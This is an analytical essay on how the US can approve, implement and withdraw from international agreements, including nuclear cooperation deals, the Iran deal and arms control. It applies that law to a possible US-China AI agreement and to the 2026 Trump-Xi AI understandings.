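On 1 December, Merkley and Markey expected a vote late that week or early the next, but the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Two days later, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reported that the agreement was likely to enter into force later in December, about five months after it was signed. The sponsors plan to seek new restrictions once Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump could veto those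 as well.

Even if Congress does not object to the US-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement, the president can decide not to complete it. In July Trump said it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

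The agreement has received little public scrutiny during the waiting period. Section 123 requires the committees to hold hearings, but by the end of November they had held none in public, according to a briefing from the Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement. Two side letters on how the governments will carry out the agreement also remain confidential.

Nuclear agreements usually take effect quickly. Kerr and Nikitin list signature and entry-into-force dates for 26 current ones, and half entered into force within about seven and a half months of signature, including the time for any steps the partner had to take at home. The slowest, with Turkey, took almost eight years. Most of these agreements open up trade that both sides want, so a limit on AI would probably meet more resistance.

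An agreement can also enter into force and then have no practical effect for years. Ronald Reagan submitted the first US-China nuclear agreement to Congress in 1985. Congress approved it but barred exports until the president certified that China would use them only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification. Bill Clinton made both certifications in January 1998, and cooperation could begin in March, more than 12 years after Reagan submitted the agreement.

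### What a similar statute for AI would need

A waiting-period statute for AI could copy much of Section 123, but it would have to do more. Nuclear exports already require a licence, so a nuclear agreement permits trade that US law would otherwise forbid, whereas an AI agreement would restrict things that companies can now do freely. Congress cannot create a licensing system or fund inspectors simply by not objecting to an agreement, so the statute would have to provide for both before any agreement existed, or Congress would have to pass a second law later.

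The statute would also need criteria for acceptable agreements. Congress might require that the other side accept equivalent limits, that the US be able to verify compliance, and that American companies not have to hand over their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Agencies that understand both the models and the means of verification would have to assess each proposal. As with nuclear agreements, a proposal that met every criterion could take effect without a vote in Congress, while one that failed any of them would need Congress to vote for it.

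The length of the delay would depend on how the statute counted days. At the faster of the UK AI Security Institute's two estimated rates, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by a little over half in 90 days, which is tolerable. But if the count stopped for recesses and restarted with a new Congress, the delay could be much longer. Barack Obama submitted a renewed nuclear agreement with Norway in June 2016, and Congress had to pass a special law approving it that December because of concerns that too few days of session remained. An AI statute could avoid this by counting calendar days and continuing the count into the next Congress.

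An AI statute would need equally careful rules for ending a filibuster. In 2015 Congress gave itself time to review the nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, but left the Senate's ordinary rules in place. Fifty-eight senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, so the resolution never reached a final vote and Obama didn't have to veto it. If an AI statute also left those rules in place, 41 senators could protect any agreement from disapproval.

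An AI agreement would probably need frequent updates, and the Atomic Energy Act offers a model for making them. Some follow-up decisions under a nuclear agreement can take effect 15 days after the government publishes notice. A similar rule could let officials revise a computing power threshold, within limits set by Congress, without another full review. Congress could keep some control by requiring regular certifications that the other side was complying, or by making the officials' authority expire unless renewed.

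### Can this route replace treaties?

The Constitution describes only the treaty route, and lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether approval by Congress can take its place. In *Treaties' End* (2008), Yale law professor Oona Hathaway argues that congressional approval can and should replace it for nearly all agreements. She counted about 2,700 congressional-executive agreements and fewer than 400 Article II treaties between 1980 and 2000.

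Hathaway found no convincing principle behind the choice of route. For example, free trade agreements usually went to both houses, while investment agreements sometimes went to both houses and sometimes to the Senate alone as treaties. Human rights agreements were treaties, but most agreements on health and education were not. Hathaway attributes this pattern to history, including the demands of slaveholding states when the Constitution was written and opposition in the 1950s to human rights treaties that might threaten segregation.

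The case for approval by both houses is partly democratic, since it gives the House a say and prevents a small minority of senators from blocking an agreement. Hathaway also argues that this route produces stronger commitments. The law that approves an agreement can also put it into effect at home, which avoids the problem in *Medellín*, where US courts would not enforce a promise the US had made. Congress can also write limits on withdrawal into that law. Julian Nyarko's later findings on how long agreements last are evidence against the claim that these commitments are stronger.

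Hathaway's figures support this argument less than they seem to. Congress authorized most congressional-executive agreements in advance, but Hathaway considers an agreement an adequate substitute for a treaty only if Congress approves it after the negotiations. The large total therefore shows that the US relies heavily on legislation, but not that Congress often votes on finished agreements.

One of the article's examples also looks weaker now. It contrasts the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had been stuck in the Senate since 1994, with trade agreements that were moving through Congress, including the one with Colombia. Congress did not approve the Colombia agreement until 2011. The Senate has still not approved the Convention, however, so the contrast partly holds.

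Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, took the opposing view in the 1995 article *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, arguing that any agreement that is a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. He reasoned that this requirement would be pointless if presidents could always choose the easier route. Tribe did not offer a complete test for such treaties, but he thought an agreement was more likely to be one if it greatly restricted American sovereignty or put Americans under the authority of outside bodies.

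John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, took a position between the two in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). He accepted that Congress can approve agreements on matters within its own powers, such as trade, but argued that agreements that go beyond those powers, or that restrict the president's powers, need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He pointed out that presidents have usually submitted arms control and human rights agreements as treaties.

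The terms of an AI agreement could determine whether majorities in Congress can approve it or it needs a treaty. Under Yoo's test, Congress could probably approve limits on commercial training runs, because it can regulate commerce, but limits on how the armed forces use AI might need a treaty. Tribe's approach would put more weight on enforcement. Majorities in Congress could approve a promise that each government would test its own companies' models, but an agreement giving an international agency the power to inspect American data centres might need a treaty.

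Courts are unlikely to settle whether such an agreement must go to the Senate as a treaty. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it was void because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate is the more practical obstacle. In March 2002 Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the secretary of state insisting that a planned nuclear agreement with Russia come to the Senate as a treaty, and President George W. Bush submitted it as one.

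### Limits on arms

Senators have defended the treaty route most firmly for arms control, but the law does not require a treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars the government from committing the US to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless a treaty or an ordinary statute authorizes it.

Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement this way. Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years. Nixon asked both houses to approve it by joint resolution, and the House did so in August by 329 votes to 7. In the Senate, Henry Jackson won an amendment urging that any future treaty not leave the US with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the resolution by 88 votes to 2 in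 September, the House accepted the changes, and Nixon signed it on 30 September.

Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the same day in May, and Nixon submitted it only to the Senate. The Senate approved it on 3 August, ten weeks after the signing, also by 88 votes to 2. The joint resolution took four months. One pair of agreements is weak evidence, but when support is overwhelming, needing a second chamber's approval may add more time than the lower voting threshold saves.

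The Interim Agreement remains the only major nuclear arms agreement that Congress has approved by joint resolution. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider future agreements of this kind only as treaties. The declaration does not change the 1961 Act, but it shows how senators might respond if a president submitted an arms agreement to both houses.

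Whether the Act would apply to an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limited. A cap on autonomous weapons would restrict the armed forces directly, so the only dispute would be whether the effect was militarily significant. A ban on companies training certain models is a harder case, because the Act covers the armaments of the United States and a commercial model is not obviously one of them. Opponents could argue that a model able to break into a hardened network is effectively a weapon, and that the armed forces buy models from the same companies. Their argument would be much stronger if the ban also covered military laboratories. A deal with China would probably have to cover them, since otherwise either government could continue the prohibited work there.

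If the Act did apply, an AI agreement approved by both houses would satisfy it. An agreement that took effect after a waiting period without a vote might not, because the Act calls for "affirmative legislation". To remove the doubt, an AI statute could expressly authorise limits on military systems within stated bounds, or exclude military systems and leave them to a separate vote.

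## US agreements made by the president alone

The president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress, so the agreement can bind the US on signature if its text allows. But the president can carry it out only with powers that the Constitution or existing law gives the office. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief and gives the office a leading part in diplomacy, but it does not mention executive agreements.

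Presidents have made international agreements on their own authority since at least 1813, when James Madison agreed with Britain to exchange prisoners during the War of 1812, according to a draft guide to US foreign relations law excerpted on the ALI Adviser, a blog of the American Law Institute. The draft also cites a study of agreements made between 1946 and 1972, which found that 5.5 percent rested solely on the president's authority, while 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute.

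Recent agreements made by the president alone mostly concern military matters, classified information and diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists several for which the State Department cited only Article II of the Constitution, including a security agreement with Ukraine, agreements on the status of US forces in Ecuador and Paraguay, and an agreement with Italy on protecting classified information.

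### What the courts have allowed

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government. In the same exchange of letters, the Soviet government assigned to the US its claims to property that nationalised Russian companies had left in America. One company had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker, and the US government sued to collect it. Lower courts dismissed the suit because New York's policy was not to enforce foreign confiscations. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that the president could make the agreement without the Senate and that it overrode state policy. The Court applied the same rule to the New York assets of a Russian insurance company in *United States v. Pink* (1942).

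The usual test of presidential power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a domestic case. President Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents' power is strongest when Congress has authorised their actions and weakest when they act against its will. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, they act in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on circumstances. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it, so Truman's order fell into the weakest category.

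A president can do a good deal even when Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden the action, as *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows. To free 52 American hostages, the Carter administration had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. An engineering company with a claim against Iran objected. The Court found that a 1977 emergency statute allowed the president to release Iran's frozen assets. No statute allowed the president to suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign governments, and the justices thought that was enough. They stressed that the decision was narrow.

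The Court went a little further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), striking down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era. President Clinton had made agreements with Germany and other countries to handle claims on such policies through voluntary funds. The agreements did not expressly rule out laws like California's, but the Court held, five to four, that the law interfered with the president's policy.

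A president might cite *Garamendi* against a state AI law that conflicted with an agreement with China. *Medellín* would weaken that argument. There the Supreme Court treated *Garamendi* and similar cases as a narrow group about settling claims, a long-standing presidential practice that has no equivalent for AI.

### Binding agreements and political commitments

Whether an agreement is binding under international law depends on what the governments intended, and the wording is the best evidence of that. Binding texts usually say what the parties "shall" do and when the agreement enters into force. Nonbinding political commitments tend to use "should" or "intend to". The State Department bases the president's authority to make political commitments on the president's power to represent the country in foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one appeals court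 has accepted that presidents can make nonbinding commitments to foreign companies, at least when those commitments are consistent with the president's domestic powers.

Binding and nonbinding agreements can have the same practical effect on the day they are signed. Under either, the president can order diplomats to open a hotline, tell the armed forces to change a procedure or have an agency share its test methods. Neither lets the president spend money that Congress has not provided or create new duties for companies without some other legal basis. A binding agreement also creates a legal obligation to the other country, so breaking it violates international law.

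A political commitment may be the only kind of agreement on military AI that a president can make alone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or a statute for militarily significant limits, but a political commitment arguably falls outside the Act because it creates no legal obligation. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without either leader signing an agreement. Thousands of weapons left service, although the US could never verify how fully Moscow had carried out its steps.

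### Which AI promises a president could keep

Notifying another government of a serious AI incident is the easiest promise to keep, since US officials only have to pass on what they already know. Making companies give those officials information is harder. In a 2023 executive order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could try this again, but the requirement would rest on a contestable reading of the statute.

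A president could also promise government testing of AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, and a president could tell it to exchange methods with a Chinese counterpart. Agencies could make testing a condition of buying a model. Without a statute, however, the president could not require testing from a developer that refused to take part and did not sell to the government.

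As commander-in-chief, the president can decide how the armed forces use AI and can require a human to approve certain decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without seeking approval from either country's legislature. A promise to follow a procedure is less likely to fall under the 1961 Act than one to give up a type of weapon, though a rule that made some weapons useless might count as a limit on armaments.

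Export licensing gives a president the most power over companies, because Congress has already delegated that power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and officials can act quickly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new Commerce Department restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The department announced them three days before Trump met Xi. A promise to change such rules would rest on a statute as well as on Article II, so it would not strictly be a sole executive agreement.

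A cap on private training within the US would need a new statute. Export controls could apply to a model or its chips when they leave the country, and the president could stop federal agencies from funding a prohibited run. Neither power would stop a company from training a large model in its own data centre.

### Could a president ban AI training anyway?

People who favour an international halt to AI development have discussed whether a president could impose one by executive agreement. One of them argued in an online forum that companies would sue and that the current Supreme Court would probably find that the president lacked the power.

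The cases mostly support this prediction. A ban that rested on the president's own powers would resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down even though he cited the Korean War to justify it. *Belmont* and *Dames & Moore* would not help much, because in those cases presidents were settling claims connected with foreign governments rather than restricting what American companies could build.

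A president would therefore look for a statute, probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that supported part of the hostage settlement. But IEEPA covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and such an interest would be hard to find in many domestic training runs. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read the law broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, it held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. A government lawyer could reply that judges defer more on national security than on taxes, and a serious AI incident might make them more cautious about overruling a president. But even with a sympathetic judge, the president would still need a legal source for the power.

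The forum argument leaves out how long a court case takes. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman less than eight weeks after the seizure, but Trump's emergency tariffs stayed in place for about a year because lower courts put their rulings on hold. An AI ban might therefore stay in force for weeks or months before a final ruling, which could be long enough if the goal was to pause one dangerous training run.

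If a court blocked the president's order to companies, the ruling would not cancel the US promise to China. Under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the US could escape the agreement only by showing that the president's lack of authority was manifest. Otherwise it would owe China a ban that its own courts would not let the president enforce. A careful Chinese negotiator would therefore want to know which statute the president was relying on.

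The same discussion turned to whether campaigners should ask for a "treaty" or an "agreement". The participant who had made the court argument objected to "international agreement" because it might suggest that a president could act alone. Another participant gave a second-hand account of how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, decided to keep "treaty". People with political experience reportedly told MIRI that "agreement" would win support more easily but sounded easier to back out of, and that "treaty" was probably closer to what it wanted.

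What an international document is called does not settle the legal question, because "treaty" has a broader meaning in international law than in US law. Under the case law, legislation is the essential part, so a campaigner who wants to restrict private AI training has to ask Congress for a law.

### The trade deals of 2025

The tariff ruling also tested deals that Trump had made without a vote in Congress. During 2025 the administration reached deals with Britain, the EU, Japan, China and others. Partners typically offered lower tariffs, purchases or investment, and the US set its tariffs below the level Trump had threatened. The deals varied in legal form. The British text stated that it was not legally binding, while Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements with provisions for entry into force.

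Many of the US tariffs in these deals rested on IEEPA, so the ruling removed the legal basis for much of Trump's leverage. Trump responded the same day with a temporary tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a rate of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The European Parliament paused work on the tariff cuts the EU had promised while it tried to find out which parts of the deal still applied.

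The truce with China, whose terms came from talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, outlasted the ruling. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that in September 2026 Trump and Xi endorsed an extension, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports was for two months. The truce's future after that appeared likely to depend on a fourth meeting between the two leaders, planned for mid-December in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

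The truce probably survived because each side could still hurt the other. Washington had chip controls and tariffs under other statutes, and Beijing controlled exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. A president who lost in court over an AI cap would have fewer other powers to use instead. Chip controls could put pressure on China, but they would not restrain the American developers China would be worried about.

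### The Iran nuclear deal

The best-known political commitment of recent decades is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with the US, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 300-kilogram cap on its stock of low-enriched uranium for 15 years, and the other parties promised sanctions relief. The text ran to well over a hundred pages with its annexes and was far more detailed than many treaties, but nobody signed it. The State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that its force depended on verification and the threat of renewed sanctions.

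Barack Obama had little chance of winning Senate approval for the Iran deal as a treaty. Republicans controlled both houses, and Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting a treaty through the Senate had become impossible. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved.

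Congress then gave itself a role through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015 after votes of 98–1 and 400–25. The act required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress, whatever its legal form. During a review of up to 60 days, Obama could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval and overrode a veto, the president would lose the power to lift them. A filibuster stopped the disapproval resolution in the Senate. The House voted down a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162, but that vote had no legal effect.

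The US lifted its nuclear sanctions on 16 January 2016, six months after the deal was concluded. Iran first had to ship out most of its enriched uranium and remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and international inspectors had to confirm the work. New START took ten months from signature to entry into force. Skipping the Senate saved some time, but Iran's physical work and the congressional review still took months.

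The Review Act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief from sanctions was justified. Trump did so twice in 2017 and then refused in October. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions under fast-track procedures, but chose not to. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the US was leaving the agreement and ordered officials to restore the sanctions. The last of them returned on 5 November. Inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits, and it largely did so for another year before exceeding them in stages.

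Trump could leave the Iran nuclear deal without a vote because Obama had carried out the US side through waivers and executive orders, which a successor could reverse. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act gave Congress ways to stop the deal or punish Iran, but no way to keep the US in. Congress could have added one, for instance by requiring a joint resolution before a president restored sanctions while Iran was complying, but there was no majority for that in 2015.

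The United States again used a nonbinding instrument after its war with Iran. The two governments signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June 2026, and the State Department reported it to Congress as nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The 2026 understandings with China

Trump and Xi have used political commitments for AI too. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and would hold the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese government called it an AI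 dialogue and put the exchange "in" November. The two versions match in substance, and neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

AI was the seventh of eight items on China's list, after law enforcement and before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. According to the same document, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

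On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to the same report.

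The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of this meeting differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). But Euronews' headline on the day of the meeting was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump wants a bilateral deal, but nobody has published a list of guardrails.

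Bessent also announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne, he first said this applied to "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule for every military decision would cover a drone's choice of target, while a rule for launching major operations might let the drone choose its target once a human had started the attack. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

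China's published record is less detailed. Yang and Wang's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the same remark in English. Xi's call for human control could cover the military, but it is a general aim rather than a rule a commander could follow.

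Nothing published from either meeting appears to bind either country in international law. The incident channel is the most definite promise, and a government that ignored it would face diplomatic rather than legal consequences. The understandings were quick to make, and both governments can act on them without a vote, but an outsider cannot yet tell what would count as breaking the military one.

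### What presidents must report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 is meant to prevent this kind of uncertainty, at least for members of Congress. It originally required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty, within 60 days of its taking effect. It did not require Congress to approve these agreements, and it did not cover political commitments.

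The law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain thousands of memos in which the State Department had told Congress what legal authority it relied on for executive agreements. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they found that reporting was incomplete and publication was even less complete. A significant number of agreements were not clearly supported by the authority cited, often because the statute concerned a general subject and did not mention international agreements. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), they found that presidents were also making important promises in nonbinding form, with even less oversight.

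Under 2022 amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act, the secretary of state must report each month on agreements signed or concluded in the previous month, and must publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect. The Act also covers nonbinding instruments that could have a significant impact on foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. For each one, the secretary must describe the legal authority in detail.

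The Congressional Research Service found that, in every statement on a nonbinding instrument that it published through July 2026, the State Department relied only on Article II of the Constitution and used the same general sentence about the president's power to represent the nation. One of those instruments was a multilateral understanding on responsible military use of AI. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing texts late or failing to publish them, and on 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

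The September incident channel would probably meet the test of significance, because it matters to relations with China. The Act might not cover the military promises. It exempts nonbinding instruments made under the Defense Department's authorities, which may include the planned memorandum on crisis communication. It also requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but does not explicitly require this for nonbinding ones. If Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI only in conversation, the administration may have no text to send, even if a committee chair asks for it.

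## How a later US government can end an agreement

Donald Trump could leave the Iran nuclear deal without congressional approval because Barack Obama had made it that way. Presidents have also been leaving Senate-approved treaties on their own for decades. A vote in Congress does more to protect the domestic law that implements an agreement than to keep the US in it.

### Withdrawal, repeal and non-compliance

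When people say that a later government might "repeal" an agreement, they may mean any of three acts:

- withdrawing from the agreement, usually by sending the other parties a formal notice under its exit clause
- repealing the statute that implements the agreement in the US
- ceasing to comply while remaining a party, which violates international law if the agreement is binding

A later government can withdraw from an AI agreement, repeal the statute that implements it, or stop applying that statute's limits, and it can do any one of these without the others. If a president withdrew from the agreement, a statute requiring licences for large training runs would normally stay in force until Congress repealed it. If Congress repealed the statute first, the US would still be obliged to its partners to keep the limits but would have no law to impose them. A president could also leave both the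 agreement and the statute in place and tell officials to approve every licence.

| Type of agreement | Withdrawing | Repealing the implementing statute | Ceasing to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president alone, in practice. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it. | Congress, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto | The president, by not carrying out the treaty; Congress, by passing a conflicting law or refusing money |
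| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably the president alone, unless the statute restricts this. Lawyers dispute it, especially for trade. | Congress, in the same way | The president or Congress, in the same ways |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Usually there is no such statute. The president can revoke any executive orders that carry out the agreement. | The president or Congress, in the same ways |

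A self-executing treaty is domestic law without an implementing statute, but only while the US remains a party, so the president's notice of withdrawal ends both the international duty and the treaty's effect in US courts.

Congress can sometimes force the president to end an agreement. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that required the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied, according to Mulligan.

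Ceasing to comply is often the easiest of the three acts, even when a statute requires compliance. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order several times while looking for a buyer. Courts rarely make the executive branch enforce a law against a particular company, so a president who disliked an AI licensing statute could try not enforcing it either.

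### How presidents came to leave treaties alone

The Constitution sets out a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. When the question first arose, in 1798, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the US. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate authorised exits in advance or approved them afterwards. Presidents began ending treaties on their own around 1900. This became much more common under Franklin Roosevelt, and presidents have usually acted alone since.

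The most important court case on the subject is *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the US would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the legislature's approval. A district judge agreed, but an appeals court did not.

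The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument, and no opinion had the support of a majority. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a dispute, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise, and that reasoning would not help a president who wanted to leave an AI treaty.

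Lower courts adopted the four justices' view, so *Goldwater* made it hard to stop a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally, though it did not establish that presidents have the power to do so. In 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the US would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1972. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed the case as a political question.

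Most legal scholars now accept that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute restricts it. The American Law Institute took this position in its 2018 restatement of foreign relations law. One argument for it is that presidents can dismiss officials whom the Senate has confirmed, so they should also be able to end treaties that it has approved.

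Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees and proposes a "mirror" rule, under which leaving an agreement takes about as much legislative approval as joining it did. Leaving a treaty would then require the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026), *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* No court has adopted the rule. It would make commitments more durable, but 34 senators, enough to block joining a treaty, could also help keep the US in one that most of the country wanted to leave.

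### Leaving agreements that Congress approved

A congressional-executive agreement raises a further problem because it rests on a statute, which a president cannot repeal. After Trump threatened to leave NAFTA, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2018 that he could do so without Congress. Congress had approved NAFTA, including its exit clause, without limiting who could use that clause, so the office reasoned that a president who used it would be carrying out the law rather than changing it.

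Critics replied that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that leaving a trade agreement affects commerce as much as joining one does. The historical record partly supports them. A scholar's survey of more than 80 trade agreements that the US had ended, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that presidents ended fewer than five without some basis in an act of Congress. But the law professor Curtis Bradley points out that presidents have also ended commercial treaties on their own, and sees no reason why they should have less power over agreements that Congress approved. No court settled the matter, because Trump replaced NAFTA with the USMCA, which Congress approved.

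A third view separates the notice of withdrawal from the statute. Leynov, in *Unilateral Executive Withdrawal from Congressional-Executive Agreements*, argues that only the president can tell foreign governments that the US is leaving, but that this power is "purely communicative" and normally cannot cancel a statute. Leynov bases the argument on early practice, such as Thomas Jefferson telling a French envoy in 1793 that the president was the only channel of communication between the US and other nations.

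Leynov allows two exceptions. A president may be able to end domestic provisions in an agreement that settles private claims against a foreign government. A statute may also lose all effect when the US leaves the agreement, if its terms make sense only while the US is a party.

Congress could approve an AI agreement with China and, in the same act, require American developers to get a licence for training runs above a certain size. On Leynov's view, a president could then tell China that the US was leaving, but developers would still need licences. If the act instead banned "any training run that the agreement prohibits", there might be nothing left to enforce once the US left. The statute's wording could therefore matter more than the number of votes it received.

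Leynov also argues that Congress may not unduly restrict the president's power to send the notice. This argument is less convincing than the claim that presidents cannot cancel statutes. In the South Africa case, Congress told the executive branch to send a notice that Reagan did not want to send, and the executive branch sent it. If Congress can require a notice, it is not obvious why it could never forbid one.

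Congress has come close to forbidding a president from withdrawing alone from the World Trade Organization. Under a 1994 act, Congress's approval of the WTO agreement ends "if, and only if" Congress passes a joint resolution to that effect. This arguably stops a president from leaving alone, but the wording concerns Congress's approval rather than the president's notice of withdrawal. In a report on the USMCA, the Senate Finance Committee wrote that the US needed Congress's consent to leave a trade agreement that Congress had approved. The USMCA statute contains no such rule, and a president could ignore the report.

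### When a later law conflicts with an agreement

Congress can stop US courts from applying an agreement by passing a later statute that conflicts with it, even if the United States remains a party. Under the last-in-time rule, when a federal statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, courts apply whichever came later. The same rule covers congressional-executive agreements, which have the same legal rank as statutes.

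An early case involved treaties with China from 1868 and 1880, which protected the right of Chinese workers living in the US to travel abroad and return. In 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates that allowed them back in. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, was on a ship home from a visit to China when the law passed, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court accepted that the law broke the treaties but upheld it because it was more recent.

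The US was still bound by its promises to China. The last-in-time rule determines which text American judges apply, but it does not change what the US owes other countries. If Congress exempted military contractors from an AI agreement, US courts would follow the exemption, but China could treat it as a violation and, if the violation was serious enough, suspend its own limits.

Under the same rule, a later treaty can override an earlier statute. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court held that a 1924 treaty with Britain had narrowed an earlier statute on searching foreign ships for alcohol. Congress had since re-enacted the statute, but the Court said it would not read a later law as overriding a treaty unless Congress had clearly expressed that purpose. This requirement gives agreements some protection against accidental repeal.

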